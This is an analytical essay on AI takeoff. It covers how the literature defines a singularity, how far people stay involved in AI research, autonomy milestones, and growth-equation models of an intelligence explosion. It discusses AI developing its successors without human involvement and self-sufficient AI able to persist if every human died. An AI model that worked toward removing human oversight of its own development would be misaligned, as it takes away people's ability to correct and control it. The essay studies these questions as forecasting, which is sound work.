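# How much human involvement an AI takeoff can tolerate

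## What counts as a takeoff, and where people enter AI research

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, advances so fast that past experience is no longer a guide to what happens next. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He traced it to John von Neumann, who in the 1950s had talked with a colleague about progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Some writers on AI use the word in this literal sense, for growth that would reach infinity in finite time, while others mean only that change will be too fast for old expectations to hold. A related term, takeoff, means a period in which AI progress becomes much faster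 than before because AI is doing AI research.

AI companies already hand a growing part of their research to their own models, while thousands of people still work on it. In the usual account of a takeoff, progress speeds up only after people have left the work. Engineers build an AI system that can do their job, the system builds a better one, and people only watch from then on. But it isn't obvious why very fast progress would have to wait until everyone has left. People disagree about whether humans must be absent from AI research before a singularity can happen, or whether it is enough that they do less of it. A good part of this disagreement comes from loose use of the words "involved" and "singularity", so both need definitions before the numbers can be debated.

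### How a new model gets made

Work on a new model starts with managers and senior researchers deciding which ideas to pursue and how to divide the company's computing power among them. Researchers turn an idea into an experiment, such as testing whether a stricter filter on the training text makes a small model predict better. Engineers write the code, start the run on a cluster of chips and watch for crashes. Somebody then has to judge whether any gain is real or came from one lucky setting, and whether it will hold at a hundred times the scale. The ideas that pass go into the big training run, and further rounds of training make the raw model useful. Staff test the finished model for ability and for danger, and executives decide whether to release it.

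*When AI Builds AI* (Helen Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held on this subject in July 2025. It divides the technical work by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep runs going, and build datasets and the simulated environments in which models train. The report also ranks the work roughly by how hard it looks to automate, starting with software and hardware engineering, followed by conducting experiments, then ideas, then strategy and leadership. The company doing this work also has to raise money, hire people and rent computers. Toner and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how the work divides up, so any statement that "AI does 80% of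 AI research" depends on what someone chooses to count.

In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues that little of AI research is inspiration. He grants that an occasional idea changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Mostly, though, he says researchers take a system that works, scale up the data or computing power, see what breaks, fix it and scale again. If he is right, AI without much originality could advance the field by itself, though more slowly than AI with new ideas. But he is describing how the field has progressed so far, and it might depend more on rare ideas if the easy scaling ran out.

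### What "involved" can mean

People can take part in this process in at least five ways, and the five don't rise and fall together.

Doing means that a person writes the code or designs the experiment. Directing means that a person sets the goal and something else carries it out. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built alone. Checking means reading the result and deciding whether to trust it. AI does some of this too, as companies now use language models on a massive scale to grade answers and filter training data. Authorising means that work stops until a person approves it, as it might before a large training run or a release. The approval can take five minutes and still delay everything by a week. People also do physical labour, which researchers tend to forget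 about. Technicians replace failed chips, build data centres and keep the power on.

A human is in the loop when the research can't go on until a person does, directs, checks or approves some step. Full automation means that AI can do every task in AI research. Both can be true at once, because a company whose models could do every task might still have a person approve some step, out of prudence or because the law requires it.

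Toner and colleagues deliberately don't separate AI that helps a researcher from AI that replaces one, because real workflows mix the two. That simplification is sensible for a report on broad trends, but it hides the difference that matters most here. Experiments still have to wait for a researcher who uses AI to get through ten times as many of them, but that wait disappears once AI replaces the researcher.

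### The feedback loop

If a company's current model can take over some of the coding, the staff can run more experiments in a month and find improvements sooner. The next model then arrives earlier or turns out stronger than it otherwise would. It can take over more of the coding and perhaps some of the analysis, so the following round goes faster still. Improvements speed up later research in two ways, since a more capable model can do tasks that its predecessor could not, and a more efficient one lets the company run more copies on the same chips. But improvements tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which works against both effects.

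People can take part at any point in this loop without breaking it. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, replaces the old picture of a single machine rewriting itself with one of many specialised tools, each removing some friction, and human researchers connecting them. One of its examples is automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires gradients, which are used to adjust each parameter, and researchers once derived these by hand for every new type of model. Software such as Theano automated this work, so many more people could build networks, and the field sped up while still relying on human researchers. The essay concludes that AI already improves itself recursively. That may be true, but if a gradient library counts as part of the loop, then the loop has been running for years at a pace nobody would call a takeoff, so its existence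 is very little evidence of its speed.

What happens to people as it turns? The Georgetown participants kept talking past one another on this, and Toner and colleagues trace the trouble to a handful of different mental pictures:

- In the "explosion" picture AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the work. The boost to productivity starts at perhaps 20% and goes on to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, while human involvement falls toward zero.
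- In the "fizzle" picture AI takes over the work in the same way, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- In the picture named after Amdahl's law (a rule from computing: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once the other parts set the pace) AI automates coding and experiments but not, say, the invention of new research programmes. People stay closely involved and progress stays manageable.
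- In the "expanding pie" picture each wave of automation uncovers new kinds of work that only people can do. Research may go very fast, with people at the centre of it.

This list includes fast progress both with people gone and with people at the centre, and slow progress in both largely automated and well-staffed laboratories. Even in the explosion picture, progress can start accelerating while people are still involved. That acceleration then overcomes early bottlenecks, and people drop out along the way. None of this is evidence about which picture is true. The participants doubted that early data could settle the question, because each camp has a ready explanation for results that go against it, and the same thing can be seen as a bottleneck or as the next source of growth.

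### Which definitions leave people out

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected quotations from 28 publications, dated 1965 to 2026, that define a singularity, an intelligence explosion or something similar. Only four of the 28 explicitly include the absence of people, and Clark wrote or co-wrote three of those. At least seven define the event by a rate or pattern of economic growth. Many of the others describe what a machine would be able to do rather than who would be doing the work.

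The oldest belongs to the last group. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. By definition, the machine could also do every intellectual task in AI research. But Good called it the last invention that people "need ever make", which leaves them free to keep inventing. He argued that such a machine would be sufficient for an explosion, not that it was necessary. His argument doesn't cover a loop between people and machines that are merely very useful, so it doesn't show that people must be out of the way first.

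Vinge goes further and includes people. He treats greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity and lists four ways to reach it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network together with its users, an interface between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the human-computer route intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely the easier one, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. In 1993 he said that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Vinge expected the human era to end soon after the singularity, but in his account people could be part of whatever brings it about.

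In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that could be checked against economic statistics. As the research wiki AI Impacts records it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise, takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy now takes something like 15 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be unlike anything in economic history. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

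The test doesn't measure who does AI research. World output could double in four years while people still staffed every laboratory. It could also stay flat while autonomous research went on in secret, and this has drawn objections. In the discussion under the essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one commenter takes 1700 as the date when growth in the world economy first looked explosive, and argues that the point of no return had already passed by then. This objection is about timing rather than autonomy. The simpler thresholds in Cunningham's collection, such as William Nordhaus's 20% growth a year (a doubling in just under four years) and Tom Davidson's 30%, don't measure autonomy either.

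Economists have also defined explosions by the shape of the curve. In 2019 Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, separated a Type I growth explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every moment, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Doubling times make the difference easy to see. If successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), growth accelerates for ever and yet never reaches infinity, because the total time needed also grows without limit. If they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, each half the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The simplest equation with the second property is

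$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+\phi},$$

where $A$ is the level of technology and $\phi$ measures how far progress so far speeds up further progress. With $\phi = 0$ growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. With $\phi$ below zero growth slows down. With any $\phi$ above zero the solution reaches infinity at time $1/(\phi A_0^{\phi})$, where $A_0$ is the starting level, and $\phi = 1$ gives exactly the halving pattern. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation would stop describing the world at some earlier point, and the interest lies in how far things get before that.

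Both types differ from a permanent increase in the growth rate, which Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* lists as a separate possibility. Its example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to a little over 2% a year. Such an increase can be transformative even if growth does not keep accelerating.

Type I and Type II are defined only by their curves, so neither definition rules out human involvement. Some of the models behind them do assume full automation. Aghion and colleagues get their most direct Type II explosion by letting machines replace everyone who produces ideas. But they also build one "without complete automation". In their worked case, machines do half the tasks in producing goods and half the tasks in producing ideas, and the number of people doing research never changes. Output still reaches infinity in finite time,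 provided that better technology raises output strongly enough. (A step in the published proof is wrong, but the result stands. Charles Jones marks the error in his own annotated copy and credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof.) The model relies heavily on the assumption that plenty of machine work can make up fairly well for scarce human work. Where it cannot, Aghion and colleagues find that scarce labour prevents the explosion. So even a mathematical singularity is possible in principle with people still doing some of the work, but whether it is possible in practice depends on how their work and the machines' work fit together.

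A software intelligence explosion is narrower. It is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with computing hardware and human staff held fixed. "Fixed" means only that nobody hires more researchers or buys more chips, so people can still be on staff. The assumption of zero staff tends to come from descriptions of what triggers the explosion. In the wording that Cunningham quotes, Davidson and Tom Houlden start from AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That gives 900 researchers' worth of work for each person replaced, close to the thousandfold rise in research effort that some arguments start from. Replacement is their assumption about where the extra effort comes from, but the explosion is the acceleration that follows, and any other source of effort would work as well if it were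 large enough.

The term "recursive self-improvement" does refer to autonomy, but sources differ on how much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) similarly quotes Clark as saying that each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, could come from the one before it "without human involvement". Scientific American, covering the same announcement, described systems that build their successors "with little human input". That is a different forecast, because a system that needs a little human input might run very fast or might spend most of its time waiting, depending on what the input is.

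Clark has since separated the two senses in another issue of his newsletter from that June, which Cunningham quotes. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the gains compound. The prosaic version allows for human involvement, since people work in those laboratories. Even the maximalist version concerns what a system can do. Clark had earlier used the phrase "no-human-involved AI R&D" for a system that could plausibly build its own successor, which he thought more likely than not by the end of 2028. A company could own such a system and still keep its researchers working.

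### Adequacy, parity, supremacy

A better way to judge how much people matter in a field is to estimate how far output would fall without them. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, does this in an April 2026 essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and compares the result with how far output would fall without the machines. The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines multiply each other's work. She guesses that modern farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machinery and 100% without people, since a combine harvester does nothing without an operator.

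Adequacy is the first point at which AI alone could make any progress, however slow. Parity is the first point at which losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. Supremacy is the first point at which output would rise if the people left. The numbers below are invented to show how this might look in AI research. The pace that people and AI reach together is set to 100 at every stage.

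| Stage in AI research | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Just past adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Just past parity | 31 | 30 |
| Cotra's "full automation" | over 75 | 10 |
| Supremacy | over 100 | 5 |

When she wrote, Cotra placed AI research in the top row, without much confidence. If all human research somehow stopped and huge teams of AI agents took over, she expected them to get catastrophically stuck within weeks. But she could also imagine tens of thousands of agents writing a lot of terrible code and still advancing the frontier a bit over some years. People probably won't notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to agents that could only just manage it.

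Cotra's milestone in the fourth row is looser than full automation in the strict sense, where no step needs a person. She earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary. People could still be doing something useful at that point.

Cotra expects a very fast takeoff to start at parity, while people are still doing work that matters. In the invented numbers, just past parity, removing the people would still cut the pace by more than two-thirds, and Cotra expects people to remain better than AI at many important subtasks then. She also expects AI progress to accelerate massively at that point, with the equivalent of millions of researchers at work instead of thousands, and the acceleration to bring supremacy within another year.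 She may be wrong about the dates and the size of the jump.

Her example of supremacy is chess. A person can now add nothing to a chess computer, and a mixed team does best when its human member defers to the machine on every move. In 1993 Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of people and computers to find out what the combination could do. So human help can be useful for a while and then stop being useful, and anyone who thinks people will stay useful in AI research needs to explain why research is unlike chess. The expanding-pie picture is one attempt, since chess doesn't create new kinds of work for its players. If AI research did reach supremacy, each person a company deliberately kept in the loop would slow the research somewhat.

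### Research without people and AI without people

Autonomous AI research is sometimes confused with autonomous AI production, which is much more demanding. A laboratory in which AI chose, ran and judged every experiment would still rely on people to wire its building and run the factories that make its chips. Cotra therefore gives one set of milestones for AI research and another for AI production, which includes chips, chip factories and their equipment, power plants and whatever else goes into making and running AI systems.

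The far end of production is what she calls self-sufficient AI, which she defines in a January 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence as a population of AI systems, with the physical infrastructure behind it, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. At first the systems might fit more copies onto existing hardware by improving their own code. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, build power stations and use robots to repair all of it. The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run a power grid through robots but people still did that job, the systems might be in trouble soon after the people died.

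Estimates of when AI might become self-sufficient differ by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra says she thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of about fifty. He argues that robot hands are still crude compared with human ones, that robots break down and are expensive to repair, and that much of the skill of running a chip factory exists only in the heads of the people who run it. Cotra replies that companies have strong incentives to train AI on exactly those skills, and that robots are limited more by poor control software than by poor hardware.

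They also discuss a weaker case, in which AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out the physical tasks. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to sustain it. Lee says it would take tens of millions, because the last 1% of a great many jobs has to be done in particular places, such as a specific mine in Chile.

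Nearly all of this is irrelevant to a takeoff in AI research. The people with earpieces would supply labour but do no research, so progress could be as fast as the computers allowed even with millions of them at work. A software intelligence explosion, which by definition runs on existing hardware, needs even less from them. They would only have to keep the power and cooling running and replace failed parts. The fact that robots can't yet run a chip factory shows that AI isn't self-sufficient, but it doesn't show that a takeoff is far off. The supply of new hardware does affect how long an acceleration can last, whether or not people are doing the research.

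### Three different claims

People who discuss a singularity often combine three claims that need separate evidence. The first is faster progress, meaning that AI improves more in a month than it would have without AI's help. This includes a doubling of the pace or a hundredfold jump that then stays level. The second is self-sustaining acceleration, in which each round of improvement brings the next one sooner without an outside push. The third is full autonomy, in which no step of the research needs a person.

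Each can occur without the others. AI research just past adequacy could continue without people but would barely progress. In the fizzle picture, a laboratory is nearly automated but its models stop getting much better. In the expanding-pie picture, progress is very fast and people are indispensable. In the half-automated economy of Aghion and colleagues, growth accelerates to infinity while the number of human researchers stays the same. Showing that AI now writes better code than engineers do provides some evidence of faster progress. Showing that the acceleration is self-sustaining also requires knowing how long human steps delay the rest of the research and how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

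## What a thousandfold rise in research effort does with no new staff

Suppose an AI company with 1,000 researchers stops hiring, and its models take on more of the work each month until the company does as much research as a million people could do without AI. Its research effort, meaning the total research work that people and AI do, counted in researcher-equivalents, has then risen a thousandfold. If the pace of progress depends on research effort, progress should now be very rapid, even though all 1,000 researchers are still there, choosing projects and checking results.

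In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. They calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of technological progress into it. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten because slow physical experiments would hold some fields back. In their scenario, though, the rise comes after AI can collectively do almost all the thinking that research needs, so human researchers could stay on without contributing much.

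A thousandfold rise may be too large a figure to assume. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that the "workforces" of the leading laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands once AI systems count as staff, which is closer to a hundredfold. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a 900-fold benchmark, but they assume that 30 AI systems working at 30 times human speed replace each researcher. They also assume that work never pauses for people to understand a result, check that it is safe or review the legal risk.

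Even so, Davidson and Houlden don't expect progress to be 900 times as fast. They use a range of 2 to 32 times for software progress, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers interviewed about such a workforce gave estimates of 2 to 20 times for overall AI progress. Most of the thousandfold argument depends on how much the extra research effort speeds up progress.

### When more people meant more ideas

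For most of history, the only way to get more research done was to have more people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster published a model of this feedback between population and discovery, which the blogger Scott Alexander retells in his essay *1960* (2019). Each person has some chance of making a useful discovery. Discoveries let the same land feed more people, and the larger population makes discoveries faster. Von Foerster's equation fitted past population figures closely, and under it the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, though the exact day was mostly a joke.

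The human population doubled faster as it grew. A table from the research organisation Forethought starts with about 200 million people in the year 0 and gives 1,100 years for the first doubling. The next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years.

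This pattern broke around 1960, when people began having fewer children than they could afford to feed. World economic growth stopped speeding up at about the same time. Alexander's explanation is that machines had taken over much of the work people did, but "tractors can't invent things", so a richer society could buy more tractors without getting many more inventions. AI might restore the old loop, because a company could pay for AI systems to do research and use the money from their discoveries to pay for more. Alexander adds that these systems wouldn't need to be much smarter than people.

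He calls the essay very speculative, and some of it depends on judging curves by eye. Growth also didn't accelerate after 1960, even though a growing share of people went into research, which suggests that researchers were getting less out of each hour as the easier discoveries ran out. The history is decent evidence that more minds produce more ideas, but much weaker evidence for how many more.

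Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because companies increase the computing power for running models roughly 2.5-fold, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as a year earlier. They say AI effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, based on annual rises of 2,400% and 4%. Measured by doubling time, the ratio is roughly 80, because AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

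If AI research effort started equal to that of all human researchers and kept growing 25-fold a year, it would still be a thousand times theirs in a little over two years. The factor of ten is the weak part of this projection. It comes from research, so it will continue only if research keeps producing improvements at that rate, which a forecast of AI progress has to work out rather than assume.

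### The progress equation

Economists who model research often use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it describes AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI technology. For now it can stand for efficiency, the amount of research work that AI does with a given amount of computing power. The left side, $dA/dt$, is the rate at which $A$ improves. $R$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant that converts effort into progress.

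The duplication exponent, $\lambda$, describes how strongly the pace of research responds to more effort applied in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. If it is 0.5, twice the effort raises the pace by only 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times the effort. Ord calls this diminishing return the "stepping-on-toes effect". Two teams may test the same idea without knowing it, or spend time coordinating to avoid doing so.

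Idea difficulty, $\beta$, describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Ord calls this the "fishing-out effect", because each catch leaves fewer fish in the pond. Tadepalli gives two examples of improvements that helped a good deal but can't be discovered again: removing duplicated text from training data collected on the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

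What matters most is the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by $A$:

$$g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With effort fixed, every improvement in $A$ lowers the growth rate. As Ord notes, a constant amount of labour therefore rules out even exponential growth, let alone a singularity. To keep the growth rate constant as new ideas get harder to find, effort has to rise just fast enough that $\beta g_A = \lambda g_R$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of effort.

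AI laboratories have been doing this by hiring. Tadepalli takes their staff growth as 0.86 log points a year, which means multiplying by $e^{0.86}$, or about 2.4. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. That second figure pools four estimates that disagree widely. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives returns to research effort, $r$, of 1.07. In other words, efficiency has doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of cumulative effort. (Other estimates of $r$ range from well below 1 to well above it.)

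In the equation, $R$ is a single total that counts a researcher-equivalent from a person the same as one from a machine. So if the equation is right, the 1,000 people at the imaginary company are no obstacle to very fast progress. But because $R$ doesn't separate human work from AI work, we also can't use the equation to tell whether those people's work is holding everything else up, as it might if some tasks were beyond AI.

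### One jump, worked through

Suppose that effort at this company jumps a thousandfold overnight and then stays level. Nobody has a good measurement of $\lambda$. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for it, so 0.5 is a reasonable starting value. With $r$ at 1.07, idea difficulty is $0.5/1.07$, or about 0.47.

Right after the jump the pace goes up by $1000^{0.5}$, which is about 32. Efficiency had been growing by 0.92 log points a year and now grows at a rate of 29. But effort no longer rises, so there is nothing to make up for the harder ideas, and the growth rate falls with every improvement. Solving the equation gives the total progress after $t$ years, measured in years of progress at the old pace:

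$$Y(t) = \frac{\ln\left(1 + \lambda g_R \cdot 1000^{\lambda} \cdot t\right)}{\lambda g_R}$$

For the first year, $\lambda g_R$ is 0.43 and the bracket is 14.6. The logarithm of 14.6 is 2.68, and dividing that by 0.43 gives 6.2, so the company makes about six years of progress in one year.

Most of the extra progress comes early. The first month brings as much progress as about 21 months at the old pace, and the first six months bring nearly five years' worth. By the end of the first year, the pace is only about twice what it was before the jump. The second year adds another year and a half of progress. After about 2.3 years the pace is back at its old level, and it keeps falling from there.

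The result depends on $\lambda$ less than one might expect:

| Duplication exponent (λ) | Pace just after the jump, compared with before | Years of old-pace progress in the first year | Years until the pace is back to its old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 times | 7.9 | 1.2 |

The initial pace differs by a factor of more than a hundred between the first row and the last, but the first year's progress differs by less than a factor of two. In every row, the company has made eight years of progress by the time the pace returns to its old level. Its effort would also have taken eight years to grow a thousandfold at the old rate of 2.4-fold a year. The jump brings that growth forward to a single night, and $\lambda$ mostly determines how quickly the company gets the benefit. The value of $r$ doesn't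 appear in the formula because it affects how much efficiency improves in an ordinary year, not how many ordinary years the jump is worth.

A thousandfold rise in research effort, spread evenly over eight years, would not accelerate AI research, because effort there has already been growing that fast. For technology as a whole, where effort grows by 4% a year, a thousandfold rise within a decade would be a huge change, and this is the case MacAskill and Moorhouse had in mind. Laboratories can't keep multiplying their staff by 2.4 every year because they would run out of people, so AI may have to supply a great deal of extra effort just to stop progress from slowing down.

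Six years of software progress in one year would still be a big event. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to software and the rest to more computing power, so six years of software progress would equal about three years of overall progress. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden point out that a real jump would be less sudden, because weaker AI systems would speed up the research first and use up some of the easy gains, leaving less for the stronger ones.

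If the company had instead kept hiring at the old rate, it would have taken nearly twelve years to catch up with the company that jumped, and would by then have needed about 26,000 times its original staff. A single jump can therefore put a company ahead for a long time without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. METR (2026), in a note on recursive self-improvement, makes the same distinction between accelerations that fizzle out and those that sustain themselves. It lists several reasons an acceleration might fizzle, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but finds none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

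### Why a singularity needs effort to keep growing

In the progress equation, the long-run pace depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its level. A company with a thousand researcher-equivalents can keep up a steady pace by doubling that number every year, but one that stays at a million will eventually slow to a crawl. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about most new technologies, which multiply researchers' productivity once at best and so can't sustain progress by themselves.

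One way to keep research effort growing without hiring is to keep buying chips. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* considers a case where AI research is automated and computing power keeps growing at a constant exponential rate. More chips can run more AI researchers and train better ones, and each improvement in software makes these researchers more productive. If this feedback from software is too weak to keep accelerating by itself, it multiplies the pace by $1/(1-r_{cog})$, where $r_{cog}$ is the return to the researchers' thinking. At 0.5 the pace doubles, and at 0.8 it becomes five times as fast. Davidson's quick best guesses for all the inputs make software progress 3.3 times as fast as today and overall AI progress 2.1 times as fast. This faster pace would be constant, with no singularity, but unlike the burst it would last for as long as the supply of chips kept growing.

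For a singularity, effort has to grow because of the progress itself. Ord shows how this works by letting research effort equal computing power, $C$, times efficiency, so that $R = CA$. A model that runs at half the cost then supplies twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the exponent on $A$ is above 1 and the curve reaches infinity in finite time. This is the same condition as $r > 1$. With the numbers from the jump, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.47, so the condition barely holds.

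But the result is very sensitive to small changes. If effort grows in step with efficiency after the same thousandfold jump, the solution reaches infinity in just over a year instead of petering out after two. Without the jump, the same feedback would take about 33 years to get there. No real company would follow either curve to its end, and a slightly lower $r$ would remove the singularity altogether. Still, while the jump can't produce a singularity by itself, it could bring one forward by decades if the feedback were already strong enough.

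All of this can happen with the same number of people, but only if each improvement in AI leads to more research. A reader suggested to Alexander that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did research itself. He agreed, but thought that might not be enough for this kind of growth. He argued that one AI might double a researcher's output, but adding a second wouldn't triple it.

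He may have been thinking of AI as a better microscope, where giving the same researcher a second one is of little use. Current systems are more flexible, because a researcher can give separate projects to separate groups of agents. But the researcher still has to decide what the agents should work on and read what they send back, and a thousand groups would send back a lot. Whether research effort can keep growing with a fixed staff depends on how much of that deciding and reading AI can take over.

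### A thousand weak researchers or one good one

The argument has another weakness, which affects even the single jump. The equation adds all research effort together, so it treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. According to the equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right. A thousand first-years could run many experiments, but perhaps none of them would think to train a large model to predict the next word and see what else it learned.

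MacAskill and Moorhouse informally define AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who could make an equal contribution. A million copies of a mediocre model might then count as a thousand researchers or as fifty, and nobody knows the number until the contribution is visible. METR considers a closely related quantity the most uncertain link in its model, namely how much a rise in AI abilities speeds up the search for better algorithms.

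Exceptional people seem to matter a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields they can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers, despite having similar brains and a similar number of years in school. Davidson and Houlden expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. They also report two estimates from the *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed forecast of an AI takeoff. AI that matched the best human programmers would make software progress 5 times as fast, and AI that matched the best researchers would make it 417 times as fast. Both numbers are guesses, but they suggest that much of the thousandfold argument depends on what kind of researcher is being multiplied.

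The usual reply is that AI won't stay at the level of the first-years. Copies get better and more numerous, and they can also get faster.

Speed is worth more than the same increase in numbers. Thirty people working at once may repeat each other's mistakes, while one person thinking 30 times as fast finishes the first experiment before designing the second. In the simple model that Davidson and Houlden use, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, and 30 times the thinking speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together they give a factor of about 15. If the whole 900-fold rise consisted of extra copies, the same model would give less than 8. (These factors also allow for the fact that experiments need computing power, which more thinking doesn't supply.)

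Davidson and Houlden estimate roughly how many extra copies of a model would be as useful as an improvement in its quality. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model with the chips it has. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They settle on 2, which means that one doubling of training efficiency is as useful as four times as many researchers. If that's right, counting only copies understates how fast research effort grows. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the equation. He uses the term "labour explosion" for a model in which AI only becomes cheaper, and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that would help more.

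In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imagined AI companies whose researchers differ in speed, number and quality. NormalCorp is an ordinary future AI company. SlowCorp has the same total computing power, but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the time, and nobody better than today's median researcher. They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match everything SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, all of them world-class and working at 50 times the speed. They argue that if SlowCorp's disadvantages slow progress so much, AutomatedCorp's advantages should speed it up by at least as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

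They discuss several ways the symmetry might fail. For example, a farm that loses most of its water loses most of its wheat, but giving it a hundred times the usual water won't grow much more. They doubt that AI research has reached the point where extra input adds so little, because the field has kept advancing while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold. To allow for crowding, they use an exponent of 0.7 for going from 800 to 4,000 employees and only 0.3 for going from 4,000 to 200,000. They also assume that the copies are diverse enough not to overlook the same good ideas, which is generous for 200,000 copies of one model.

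Even with these allowances, their guess is fairly modest for so large a workforce. Fifty times the staff at 50 times the speed does 2,500 times as much research work, before counting any gain in quality, but they expect only 20 times the pace. That implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.38 in the equation. Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 from a 900-fold rise implies about 0.31. So people who take very fast AI researchers seriously expect results between the first two rows of the table, or roughly four to six years of software progress in the first year after a single thousandfold jump.

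Better quality and higher speed answer part of Tadepalli's objection. He accepts that quality and quantity can substitute for each other within a single task, since ten decent attempts at a piece of code may be as useful as one excellent attempt. His objection is about research as a whole, where extra attempts at one task don't help with another that AI can't yet do. If a company's models wrote superb code but were poor at judging which experiments were worth running, a thousand times as much code would have to wait for the few people who could judge.

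## How far the remaining human tasks limit the speed-up

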